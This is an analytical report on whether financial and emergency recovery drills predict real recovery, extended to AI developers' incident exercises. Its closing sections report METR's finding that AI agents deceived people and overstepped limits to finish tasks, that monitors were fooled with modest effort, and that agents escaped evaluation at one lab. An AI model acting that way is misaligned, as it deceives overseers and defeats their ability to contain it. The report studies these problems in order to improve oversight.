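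SIFMA's 98% success rate may mean that about 22 of roughly 1,100 attempted connections failed. Its list of faults supports this reading, because it includes connection problems. But the opening pages read more naturally as giving a success rate among connections that already worked, which would exclude firms that never got through. For example, if firms planned 1,150 connections, 50 never worked, and 22 of the remaining 1,100 had failed transactions, SIFMA could correctly report 98% even though only 94% of the planned connections succeeded.

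It is also unclear how SIFMA counted firms that connected but sent no transactions. If connecting alone counts as a success, the 98% combines connection checks with completed trades.

SIFMA counts a connection repaired within the test window as a success. This is defensible, since repairs are a large part of any real recovery, but a connection that worked at once gets the same mark as one that needed three hours of phone calls. Estimating how long markets would be down requires the share of connections that worked first time and the time each repair took, and SIFMA publishes neither.

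SIFMA's *2024 Industry Test Results Summary* (2024) gives the same figure of about 98%, but this is weak evidence of steady performance because SIFMA evidently reuses its text. Both summaries describe their year as the third in which the compulsory test ran alongside the voluntary one, and the 2024 summary gives the date as 14 October, which was the date of the 2023 drill. SIFMA may well recalculate the percentage each time, but readers can't confirm that without the underlying counts.

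### How many passes support a reliability claim?

If a firm completes its trades from the backup site and the exchange confirms them, the firm has passed, but this shows only that its recovery worked once. To estimate how often it would work, the firm needs more passes, and a standard formula gives the number.

Let R be the chance that any one recovery attempt works, and assume that the attempts are independent and R stays the same. The chance of n passes in a row is then Rⁿ. A system that works 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten passes can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

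To rule it out with confidence C, the firm needs enough passes that a system with reliability R would manage them all with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of passes is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, this is −2.303 / −0.105, or 21.9, so the firm needs 22 passes. For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, it is 58.4, so the firm needs 59 passes.

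| Reliability to show | Passes needed at 90% confidence | Passes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |

Confidence here describes the test method. A firm that requires 22 straight passes will wrongly accept a system that is 90% reliable or worse at most one time in ten. This doesn't mean a system that passes has a 90% chance of being reliable, because that chance also depends on what the firm knew about the system beforehand.

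A yearly drill builds up this evidence very slowly. A firm that had passed every year since SIFMA's series began in 2003 would have 24 passes by now, enough to claim about 91% reliability at 90% confidence. Even this assumes that its backup system has not changed substantially since 2003.

The formula can also be solved for R, the lowest reliability consistent with a set of passes. If six AI developers each pass one recovery drill, R at 95% confidence is the sixth root of 0.05, or about 0.61. Six passes out of six are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

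That result assumes that the six trials are independent and the developers' systems are equally reliable. If some developers are better than others, 39% is still an upper limit on their average failure rate, but it is a poor guide to any one developer's rate. A single pass by one developer rules out only a failure rate above 95% for that developer. If all six depend on the same cloud provider, the trials aren't independent, and the limit is higher than 39%.

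The formula also applies only if there were no failures. With one failure, a firm needs 38 tests instead of 22 for the 90% claim, and 93 instead of 59 for the 95% claim. The rule on repairs therefore affects what a firm can claim. Suppose a firm runs 22 tests, and one fails in the morning but works after a repair at noon. If the firm claims that its recovery works within the test window, it has 22 passes and can claim 90% reliability at 90% confidence. If it claims that recovery works first time, it has 21 passes and a failure, and can claim only about 83%. Either claim is legitimate, but the firm has to choose before the test. Inconclusive results should be left out of n, but relabelling failures as inconclusive makes the calculation worthless.

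### Connections that succeed or fail together

SIFMA's 1,100 connections provide less evidence than 1,100 independent tests would. The roughly 100 firms had around 11 connections each on average, often from the same backup site, with the same staff and network settings. If a firm runs all 11 from one site and that site doesn't start, they all fail. Extra trades aren't independent tests either. A broker that sends Cboe two thousand orders instead of two learns more about the link's capacity, but it has still moved to its backup only once.

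Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if a firm's connections succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. For N connections in equal groups of m, the effective number of independent trials is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 1,100 connections fall into groups of 11, one group per firm, a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduces the evidence to the equivalent of 550 independent trials. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 183, and a correlation of 1 to 100, one for each firm. Nobody has published the real correlation. If all the connections were independent, the 95% confidence interval for an observed success rate of 98% would be roughly 97% to 99%. With only 100 effective trials, it would be about 93% to nearly 100%.

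The pattern of failures matters as well as the number. If 22 connections failed, two firms could have been cut off from every market they tried while the other 98 had no failures. Or 22 firms could have lost one connection each while the other 78 had no failures. The published rate is 98% in both cases, but a regulator would respond to them very differently.

Connection failures can also be linked through a market, because if its backup system fails to start, every firm that tries to reach it can fail to connect. The test included more than 80 market organisations, with up to about 14 connections each on average. SIFMA does not say how many of the failed connections in 2025 had this cause.

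## Does a good drill result predict recovery from a real incident?

A good result predicts recovery fairly well when the real incident calls for the same actions as the drill. Two well-documented failures at US exchanges called for different actions. In November 2025 CME had a backup site and decided not to move to it. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) started its backup system for maintenance and then failed to turn it off. The annual tests described above mainly check whether a backup works when everyone has agreed to use it, so a perfect score would have done little to predict how either exchange handled its incident.

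### CME's decision to wait

CME Group, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, runs its markets from a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, which it sold to the data-centre company CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents. On the evening of 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving Day, the cooling failed and the temperature inside rose above 100°F (38°C). CME told customers at 21:41 Eastern time that its markets had halted. Most trading resumed the next morning, after about 10 hours (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, 2025) or more than 11 (market data in The Financial Express, *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage*, 2025).

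CME never moved to its backup site near New York City. Doherty and colleagues, reporting for Bloomberg, attribute this to early information that the outage would be brief, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the situation. CME Group's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 attributes the cooling failure to human error and reports that the company "made the decision to temporarily halt our markets", but its account of the outage doesn't mention the backup site. It is therefore well established that CME chose to halt, but somewhat less certain why it didn't switch sites. The reported reason is plausible, since CME was emailing customers that the fix would come in the "near term".

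The forecast was wrong partly because the repair went badly. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne blamed the outage on staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and CME said the first repair attempts made matters worse and led several chillers to fail. There had also been some warning. A confidential analysis of the outage, cited in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), dates CyrusOne's first message to clients to 04:19 Central time that morning, more than 16 hours before CME announced the halt.

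Waiting may have been reasonable at first, because moving to another site takes time and carries its own risks, and the exchange has to move back afterwards. But a series of reasonable decisions to wait can add up to a very long outage. Suppose a move takes three hours, and every hour the engineers predict that the cooling will be back within another hour. Waiting looks better than moving each time. If the cooling is still down after ten hours, the exchange would have been much better off moving at the start.

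A deadline fixed in advance avoids this. The exchange could commit to moving if trading has not resumed after, say, 90 minutes, regardless of the latest repair estimate. A drill could test whether managers follow this rule when given a series of optimistic estimates.

The drills CME's customers know don't appear to test the decision to switch to the backup site. CME Group's *Business Continuity Management* offers them two recovery exercises a year, the exchange's own and FIA's, and FIA's had taken place only weeks before the outage. CME Group's *Disaster Recovery Scenarios* covers a disaster that closes all of CME's Chicago-area data centres and the loss of only the room with its main trading systems, while customers' machines elsewhere in the building keep running. Both scenarios begin with CME already sending customers to New York. Under CME Group's *CME Globex Disaster Recovery Process*,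 recovery starts once CME determines that a disaster recovery event has occurred, but the document sets no time limit or other test for that decision. CME may well have unpublished criteria.

The outage is not evidence that the New York site would have failed, because nobody tried it. It is evidence that the usual drill measures only one of two things that matter:

chance of timely recovery at the backup = chance that managers decide in time × chance that the backup then works

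If the backup works 98% of the time but managers decide to switch to it in time in only half of real incidents, the chance of recovery at the backup is 49%. When the organiser of a drill announces the failover time in advance, the drill doesn't test that decision, so its expected success rate is 98%.

The recovery was still incomplete after reopening. CME Direct, a trading platform that the exchange provides, stayed offline for most of Friday, and Doherty and colleagues report that some market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) held back until they were sure the fault was gone. A drill with cooperative participants and artificial trades does not reproduce that hesitation.

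Ordinary operations also produce more evidence about reliability than one Saturday drill a year. WatersTechnology's *CME's Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026) lists further major outages at CME on 27 January and 25 February 2026, and counts seven at its clearing business in 2025, totalling 16 hours and 50 minutes. An organisation's drill results are best read alongside a record of its actual outages.

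CME is moving its markets to Google's cloud, and a new recovery site in Dallas has been open for testing since June 2026, according to CME Group (2026). Old drill results will soon be less useful for predicting recovery there, because years of successful connections to New York are weak evidence that connections to Dallas will work.

### NYSE's backup that stayed on

NYSE's failure began with a backup that worked. Each morning the exchange holds an opening auction for every share it lists, collecting orders beforehand and setting one price at which to match them. On 24 January 2023 it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), the regulator's settlement order, traces this to the recovery system. NYSE agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. They are very detailed, however, and the main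 steps were these:

1. On the evening of 23 January, staff started the backup trading system, at a separate data centre, so that they could do planned hardware maintenance. Afterwards they ran the shutdown commands on the main system by mistake. That system was already off, and the backup kept running.
2. At about 23:00 an automated check of the backup failed for two reasons: the maintenance was unfinished, and the backup was still on. Staff noticed only the first reason and marked the failed check as resolved, without a full investigation or a supervisor's approval.
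3. The main system started at 00:19. Both systems then competed to connect to the shared service that publishes US share prices. The backup got there first for the 2,824 securities and sent left-over quotes with a price of zero and a quantity of zero.
4. Another NYSE system picked up the published quotes and recorded that those securities had already been quoted that day. The main system treated this as proof that their auctions were over.
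5. Staff discovered the double running, shut down the backup at 01:48 and restarted the main system. The restart cleared the false record, but the other system sent it straight back. By about 03:33 staff believed that everything was fixed.

At 09:30 the 2,824 securities went directly into ordinary trading. Prices in some jumped, trading paused in 84, and exchanges later cancelled more than 4,000 trades. At 09:48 NYSE published a notice that its status was normal. Staff did not learn until 10:09 that auctions had not taken place, and at 10:53 they still didn't know how many had been missed. NYSE paid member firms more than $5.77 million for their losses and paid the SEC a $9 million penalty.

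The industry had held its compulsory test the previous October. Such a test is good at finding a backup that won't start, but NYSE's backup started without difficulty, and switching back from it caused the trouble. After the October drill, exchanges have the rest of the weekend to get the switch back right, and the published success rates don't cover that stage.

NYSE also had no procedure for checking that the auction had happened. It monitored whether each security was open for trading, and the 2,824 securities were, so the monitoring did not reveal the problem. NYSE has since added a procedure for checking auctions and now keeps its own record of which ones have taken place. It also requires a second person to approve any override of a failed check, and runs a separate check that the backup is off before the main system starts.

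A drill could include all of these. The clock would keep running until the main system had completed a normal opening with the backup off, and a status light would not count as confirmation. An AI developer would have to check a restored chatbot's safety filters in the same way.

### What studies of emergency exercises have found

Two outages can show that an organization with a good drill record may still perform poorly in a real incident, but not how often that happens. Most of the systematic research on this comes from hospitals and public health agencies, which hold many exercises and sometimes face real emergencies. That research shows that exercises uncover faults and help participants learn, but it provides very little evidence on whether a high score predicts good performance later.

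In *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (2004), Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of hospital training, 17 of them on disaster drills. The drills seemed to familiarise staff with procedures and expose weaknesses in plans, but most of the studies had serious design flaws, and the reviewers thought the evidence too limited for firm conclusions. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reached a similar position from a larger literature in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017). Participants often reported more knowledge and confidence after an exercise, but few studies followed them into a real emergency.

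Self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for measured performance. A person can feel ready after a well-run tabletop exercise and still have the wrong password. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because people tend to do better the second time they take the same kind of test, whether or not they could handle a different emergency.

In a 2018 study subtitled *Does it Contribute to Preparedness or is it Ritualism?*, Verheul and colleagues tried to measure learning more directly by comparing earlier and later evaluation reports, 32 in all, on exercises for crisis teams in Dutch hospitals. If the teams were learning, the number of points for improvement should have fallen. It fell in six categories, rose in six and stayed the same in two. Only about 30% of the points had any link to the exercise's stated objectives. The count is a crude measure, because a sharper evaluator can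 find more faults even in a better team. The result therefore doesn't prove that the exercises were useless, but the hospitals could not establish from these reports that they worked.

In a study published in 2020, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. Those who had taken part in earlier exercises generally felt better prepared. This evidence bears more directly on the question than a classroom test, but people who attend exercises may differ from those who don't, and the workers were judging their own readiness after the event.

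The public inquiry into the bombing found that a large exercise about a year earlier had exposed poor communication between the police control room and the other emergency services, including the risk that one overloaded police officer would become a bottleneck. The police had a year to fix the problem but did not, and it recurred on the night, when fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene. In this respect, a failure in the exercise accurately predicted the real response.

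Failures probably are more informative than passes in general, because a drill is usually easier than an emergency. An invented example makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose half of all firms are ready for a real incident, a ready firm passes an easy drill 95% of the time, and an unready firm passes it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a firm is ready after a pass is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

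A pass raises the estimated probability that the firm is ready from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. If the drill is made harder in ways that mostly affect unready firms, so that only 30% of them pass while 95% of ready firms still do, a pass raises the estimate to 76%.

Nobody knows the true percentages for recovery drills. To estimate them, researchers would have to score many organisations, wait for real incidents, and have someone who had not seen the scores judge the recoveries. If 100 firms took part and 2% of them had a serious incident each year, it would take 15 years to collect 30 cases, by which time the early scores would describe systems that no longer existed. Without waiting for such a study, organisers can make drills harder for an unready firm to pass, as regulators in other fields have done.

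### Attacks that the defenders don't expect

Participants in the October drills know what will happen and when, so the drills can't show whether staff would notice a problem, or how they would behave before they knew what was wrong. NYSE's staff took 39 minutes after the opening to find out about the missing auctions, and no announced test would have measured that delay.

European financial regulators answer this objection with threat-led penetration testing, in which hired attackers imitate a real adversary against a firm's live systems. The European Central Bank published a common framework for these tests, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by the authorities to carry out such a test, normally at least every three years,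 though an authority can ask for more or fewer. The ECB revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to fit the new law.

Secrecy is central to the method. Inside the firm, only a small control team knows about the test and manages its risks. Outside the firm, the hired attackers, the specialists who research the firm's likely enemies and the test managers at the authority also know. The firm's defenders, known as the blue team, do not know, so they have to treat anything suspicious as real.

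The specialists first study who might plausibly attack the firm and how, then use this to write scenarios aimed at its critical functions. The attackers, or red team, then carry out the scenarios. Under DORA's technical rules, this active phase must last at least 12 weeks, which gives the red team time to move slowly and hide, as a capable intruder would. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login that a real attacker might have obtained with more time, so the test can still reach internal systems when the outer defences are good.

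After the attack phase, the control team tells the defenders what has been going on. The red team has four weeks to report what it did, and the blue team has ten weeks from the end of the attack to report what it saw. The two sides then replay the attack, compare their records and do some "purple teaming", in which they work together on what the defenders could have done and on attacks that the test didn't get to. The firm then gives the authority a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authority issues an attestation, which other EU authorities can recognise. It certifies that the test met the legal requirements, but not that the firm is secure.

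A hidden red-team test is far more demanding than a scripted Saturday drill, and a clean result would be stronger evidence. But it leaves a large gap as a test of recovery. The red team has to prove that it could reach a critical system without damaging it, so the defenders practise detection, investigation and containment but may never have to rebuild anything. A hidden test is also poorly suited to an industry-wide drill, because a hundred firms are unlikely to keep it secret for long.

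A joint drill could reproduce the uncertainty of a full attack without staging one. The organiser might tell firms that a failure will occur within a six-week window but keep the hour and the cause from the responders. A control team in each firm could stop the exercise if it threatened customers. The responders would have to notice the fault, decide whether to switch, and restore a system on an isolated copy. The October drills omit the first two steps. Using a copy would also let the organiser actually damage the data.

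### Scores that somebody else can check

On the night before NYSE's failed opening, its staff marked their own failed check as resolved. They acted in good faith and had an innocent explanation that was partly correct, but nobody else had to agree with it. A firm that scores its own drill is in the same position and has more at stake.

US nuclear power stations also score themselves, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks their assessments. Every two years each site holds a full exercise, normally with the state and local authorities that would protect the public. NRC inspectors observe the operator's staff, and FEMA evaluates the authorities. Afterwards the operator must critique its own performance, and the inspectors compare that critique with what they saw. The operator can correct mistakes it reports, but may receive a formal NRC finding if its critique misses an important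 one, so it has a good reason to be hard on itself.

Between these exercises, the NRC follows a figure called Drill/Exercise Performance. The counting rules are in *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline*, a document from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and the NRC uses them in its oversight. The indicator is the percentage of opportunities that staff handled correctly and on time over the previous eight quarters:

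score = 100 × (opportunities handled accurately and on time) / (all opportunities)

An opportunity is any occasion when staff must classify the emergency on a four-step scale, notify the state and local authorities, or recommend how to protect the public, for example by evacuation. They usually have 15 minutes for each. Opportunities arise in the big exercises, smaller drills, suitable simulator sessions and any real emergencies. If staff misclassify an event, the later notification and recommendation will probably be wrong too, so under the rules these linked errors count as one failure. This is a practical way to handle linked failures, which make SIFMA's 1,100 connections hard to interpret.

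| Score over eight quarters | NRC colour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Green | Normal inspection |
| 70% to below 90% | White | Extra attention from the NRC |
| Below 70% | Yellow | A stronger response |

The indicator has no red band, the NRC's most serious category.

The rolling window steadies the score, but a bad quarter can still change a plant's rating. Suppose a plant has 120 opportunities in eight quarters and handles 111 of them properly, for a score of 92.5%. In the next quarter it handles only 10 of 15 properly, and those results replace a quarter in which it handled all 15. Its score falls to 106 out of 120, or 88.3%, and its rating turns white. One poor performance in a small drill rarely has this effect, and the plant can't erase a bad quarter by doing well once.

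The most useful feature for a recovery drill is that everyone knows beforehand what counts as an opportunity and what counts as success, so a firm can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing attempt was only practice. Publication also helps. Anyone can look up a plant's colour rating, whereas SIFMA and FIA don't publish results for individual firms.

A copy of the indicator would have the same weaknesses. Operators collect the data themselves, and the NRC checks only some of it. Operators also write many of the scenarios, so they can influence how hard the opportunities are. The three jobs are all part of the early response, so a plant could score 100% without showing that it can bring a damaged reactor under control, let alone return it to service. No US plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island in 1979 since the NRC introduced the indicator in 2000, so nobody can say how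 well a green score predicts performance in such an accident.

An AI industry version would therefore need to give participants different tasks, such as choosing a clean backup, confirming that no stolen credential still works, and deciding when a service is safe to reopen. An outside observer could record when they completed each task and whether the evidence supported their judgment.

### One default at 38 clearinghouses

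Hidden attacks and outside observers improve the evidence about a single organisation, but they don't show what happens when many organisations need the same help at once. In November 2025, 38 clearinghouses around the world rehearsed that problem with many of their members by simulating the collapse of an imaginary firm that was a member of all of them. *CIDS 2025* (2026), from the clearinghouses' trade association CCP Global, describes this International Default Simulation.

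When a member defaults, the clearinghouse is left holding the member's side of every trade. It has to act quickly because prices may move against it. It typically makes offsetting trades to limit the risk (hedging), then auctions the positions to the surviving members or sells them in the market. It also tries to transfer the failed member's customers, with their positions and collateral, to other members (porting). Each clearinghouse rehearses these steps alone. But the largest banks and brokers belong to many clearinghouses, and a real default by one of these firms would start the same process at all of its clearinghouses within hours.

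CCP Global's *Default Simulation Exercises by CCPs* explains that a joint exercise can reveal bottlenecks in hedging, auctions and the sale of collateral when several clearinghouses begin them together. Suppose ten clearinghouses each need two experienced interest-rate traders to price the failed firm's positions, and the surviving members have twelve to lend. Each clearinghouse would pass its own test, because it needs only two of the twelve. In a real default, the ten would need twenty traders at once, eight more than the members could lend.

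This kind of shortage appeared in the exercise. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes 2025 CCP Global Default Simulation findings* reports that the clearinghouses and their members managed to run the default process in many places at once, but experienced people were scarce and several clearinghouses often wanted the same specialists, such as traders who could carry out hedges. The clearinghouses also used different procedures and ways of communicating, which made more work for members dealing with many of them. Participants in FIA's drill who had to follow eight conference calls had a similar problem.

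Bulusu (2026) reports in *CCP Global simulated default exercise points to resilience of clearing members* that 35 of 36 clearinghouses completed the central task of hedging or closing out the imaginary firm's positions. The official total is 38 clearinghouses, so two may have skipped that part or not returned results. The result is encouraging about procedures, but it can't show that the hedges would have been available at a tolerable price, since nobody was really selling.

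The 2025 drill added a module on porting, the transfer of a defaulting firm's customers to other firms. A firm that takes on these customers has to check who they are under anti-money-laundering laws, and PostTrade 360's *Clearing system is default ready but CCP drill surfaces AML KYC strains* reports that these checks strained the process. A clearinghouse practising alone with a short list of cooperative customers could easily overlook this problem. In a real default, thousands of customers might need new firms at the same time, and the speed of the checks would determine how many found one before the clearinghouse had to close their positions.

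Five authorities advised on the design, followed the exercise and surveyed the participants: the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and BaFin, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Their report, the Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026), came out on 19 June 2026, seven months after the exercise. ESMA's statement on it, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Contributes To Global CCP Fire Drill Exercise* (2026), lists what the authorities want from the next round:

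- The industry should make procedures and communications less fragmented, and use shared portals more.
- Tests of porting should be closer to real operating conditions.
- Organisers should consider a voluntary "market stress overlay", a common scenario of falling or swinging markets that applies to every clearinghouse.

The last of these matters most for prediction. A member big enough to belong to 38 clearinghouses would probably fail only during turmoil, which would also keep the surviving members' traders busy with their own losses. An exercise that leaves out the turmoil will overestimate how many traders are free to help. The overlay is also voluntary, and the clearinghouses that expect to struggle under stress have the most reason to decline it.

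The simulation also had the other two problems, because participants knew it was coming and much of the evidence about how it went comes from their own survey answers. But it could find faults that 38 separate exercises might miss. The authorities also reported on the 2023 round, which covered 33 clearinghouses, so they can check whether a weakness found in one round remains in the next. Manchester's emergency services had that information in 2016, but it didn't help anyone because the fault remained.

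## What have AI developers rehearsed together, and what must they rehearse by law?

AI companies and US government agencies held two joint exercises in 2024. Participants talked through an imaginary incident in each, and nobody restored a system. Since then, six companies have agreed to share threat information, and four developers have let the same outside organisation assess their most capable internal models. California requires the largest developers to publish how they respond to serious incidents, but does not require them to practise the response.

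### The government's two tabletop exercises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of US critical infrastructure, held the first exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts. According to CISA, it was the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents.

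CISA names 13 companies that took part: OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, Scale AI, Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Cranium and Robust Intelligence. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Justice, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also took part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are not named, though the list ends with "other leading technology firms", so one of them may have taken part. At least five of the 13 named companies mainly sell security products, so this was not really a rehearsal among AI developers.

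The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an "AI-enabled system", a term that could cover a developer's own model or a power company's forecasting tool. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, as Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported. It has since made scenarios available through its web page on the exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, so other organisations can use them. The JCDC is CISA's partnership with industry, and it ran both exercises. They had four main objectives:

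- explore what companies and government could usefully tell one another during an incident involving an AI-enabled system;
- examine how companies would respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages;
- find weaknesses in response plans, information sharing and resilience "during and following" a major incident;
- assess what US agencies, industry and international participants need in order to work together.

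Only the third of these comes near recovery, and a discussion can at most find gaps in the plan for it.

The best-supported benefit of the first exercise is that people learned whom to call. Clayton Romans, then the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that it helped CISA identify the right contacts in companies, and helped companies identify theirs in government. Kyle Wilhoit of Palo Alto Networks described it as a chance to discuss current threats and hypothesise about future ones. The executives quoted in CISA's press release are more enthusiastic but less specific, and several work for companies that sell AI security products.

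Four hours is also little time for so many people. If 50 participants had shared it equally, with no opening remarks or breaks, each would have had less than five minutes to speak. In that time, a participant could explain whom a company would notify, but could hardly go through how it would rebuild a compromised research cluster.

In the second exercise, later in 2024, CISA tested a draft of its playbook for working with companies on AI security incidents. It did this with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that use AI. A draft gives participants specific steps to disagree about, so this exercise was probably better at finding faults than a general discussion. Including the infrastructure operators was sensible because a water company that relies on a model has to know what to do when the developer withdraws it.

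CISA planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 and released it in January 2025. The playbook is meant to help government, industry and international partners work together, and the exercises tested the contacts and procedures they would use. The second exercise used a draft, so it is only indirect evidence about the final version. CISA's page on the series lists no third exercise, but it was written before the playbook came out, so there may have been a later one.

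### Sharing threats through the Frontier Model Forum

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum share only three kinds of information under their March 2025 agreement: vulnerabilities in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats (such as particular attackers and their methods) and dangerous capabilities (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons).

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. They include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. Another is strengthening incident response plans by working out procedures and countermeasures for a specific threat in advance.

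Suppose one member discovers that an intruder used a contractor's login to reach its training cluster, then hid a second login in the software that schedules jobs. It tells the other five members. All six can then add a step to their plans, so that staff search the scheduler before they declare a cluster clean, and only one of them had to suffer a break-in to learn this. But nobody has tried the new step yet, and only one engineer at each company may know how to do it.

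The three categories also suit knowledge about attacks better than knowledge about recovery. If a member needed nine days to rebuild a cluster because its list of machines was out of date, the others would benefit from knowing. The outdated list might count as a weakness under the agreement, but the Forum's examples are more like adversarial inputs and data poisoning. Members that wanted to exchange drill results routinely might have to widen the agreement or sign another one.

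The Forum reports that information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how large they were or whether any concerned recovery. The more solid achievement is the legal and technical system the Forum built to let competitors exchange sensitive findings while protecting trade secrets and complying with antitrust law. The organisers of a joint drill would need something similar. The Forum also wants to bring in other developers and explore sharing information with governments.

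### What companies rehearse on their own

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. According to the story, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), they consider the most likely event to be a large cyberattack that cuts off access to banking, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be a group of AI agents that escapes from a company's internal test environment, or a criminal who finds a new use for an already available model.

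These sound like good scenarios for a recovery drill, but the planning reportedly "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress", because the executives expect a public revolt and want to influence the laws that follow. Preparing for political consequences is reasonable for a company in this position, but it doesn't show whether the company could stop the agents, rebuild its systems and safely reopen.

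The only on-record statement came from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. As described, these are tabletop exercises. Anthropic declined to comment. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also covered the planning, but both relied on Axios and so don't independently confirm it.

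Older company documents contain similar promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, made its Preparedness team responsible for managing "safety drills" and set up an advisory group to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. A commentary from the time, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, quotes a further commitment to hold such drills regularly to "stress-test against the pressures of our business". This suggests the drills were meant at least partly to test whether safety decisions would hold under commercial pressure. This is worth rehearsing, as CME's decision to wait in 2025 suggests. But the promise is three years old, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI does now.

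The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. Anthropic replaced that version in 2026.

AI developers that run large online services very probably practise failover, and some may do it often. But a customer or a regulator can't give them credit for tests whose scope and results are private.

### One assessor at four developers

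The closest precedent for a shared outside check is a risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the advocacy group Secure AI Now says the assessment is probably the first of its kind and wants Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory.

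METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It broke this into three parts:

1. What could the agents do? METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about their internal use of agents.
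2. Would they attempt something harmful? METR collected incidents from public documents, from its own tests and from private reports by the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
3. Would the safeguards stop them? A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read much of a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

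METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down.

That last conclusion, about containment, shows the difference between an assessment and a drill. METR inferred from the agents' abilities that a company trying hard would contain them. It didn't time a company's staff as they looked for a planted rogue deployment, shut it down, checked that no copies remained and returned the cluster to service. The inference may well be correct, but it assumes that the company notices the problem and makes it a high priority, which NYSE's staff did not do when their backup stayed on.

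METR also expected the conclusion to become outdated quickly, because more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. Agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped in July 2026, two months after METR published the assessment.

The assessment is still encouraging for a joint drill, because four competitors let the same outsiders examine sensitive internal systems, and one of them let an outsider attack its monitoring for weeks. METR argues that an assessment of a whole company can be repeated periodically, and considers this more promising than assessing each model once, on release. A recovery drill would need the same kind of access and the same regular schedule. It would also be more demanding for the developers, since their own staff would have to carry out the recovery while someone else assessed them.

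The CISA exercises supply contacts, the Forum's agreement supplies a legal basis for sharing information, and METR's assessment supplies an outside examiner with access. A joint live recovery test would need all three, but none of these efforts was such a test.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish, and review every year, a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents".

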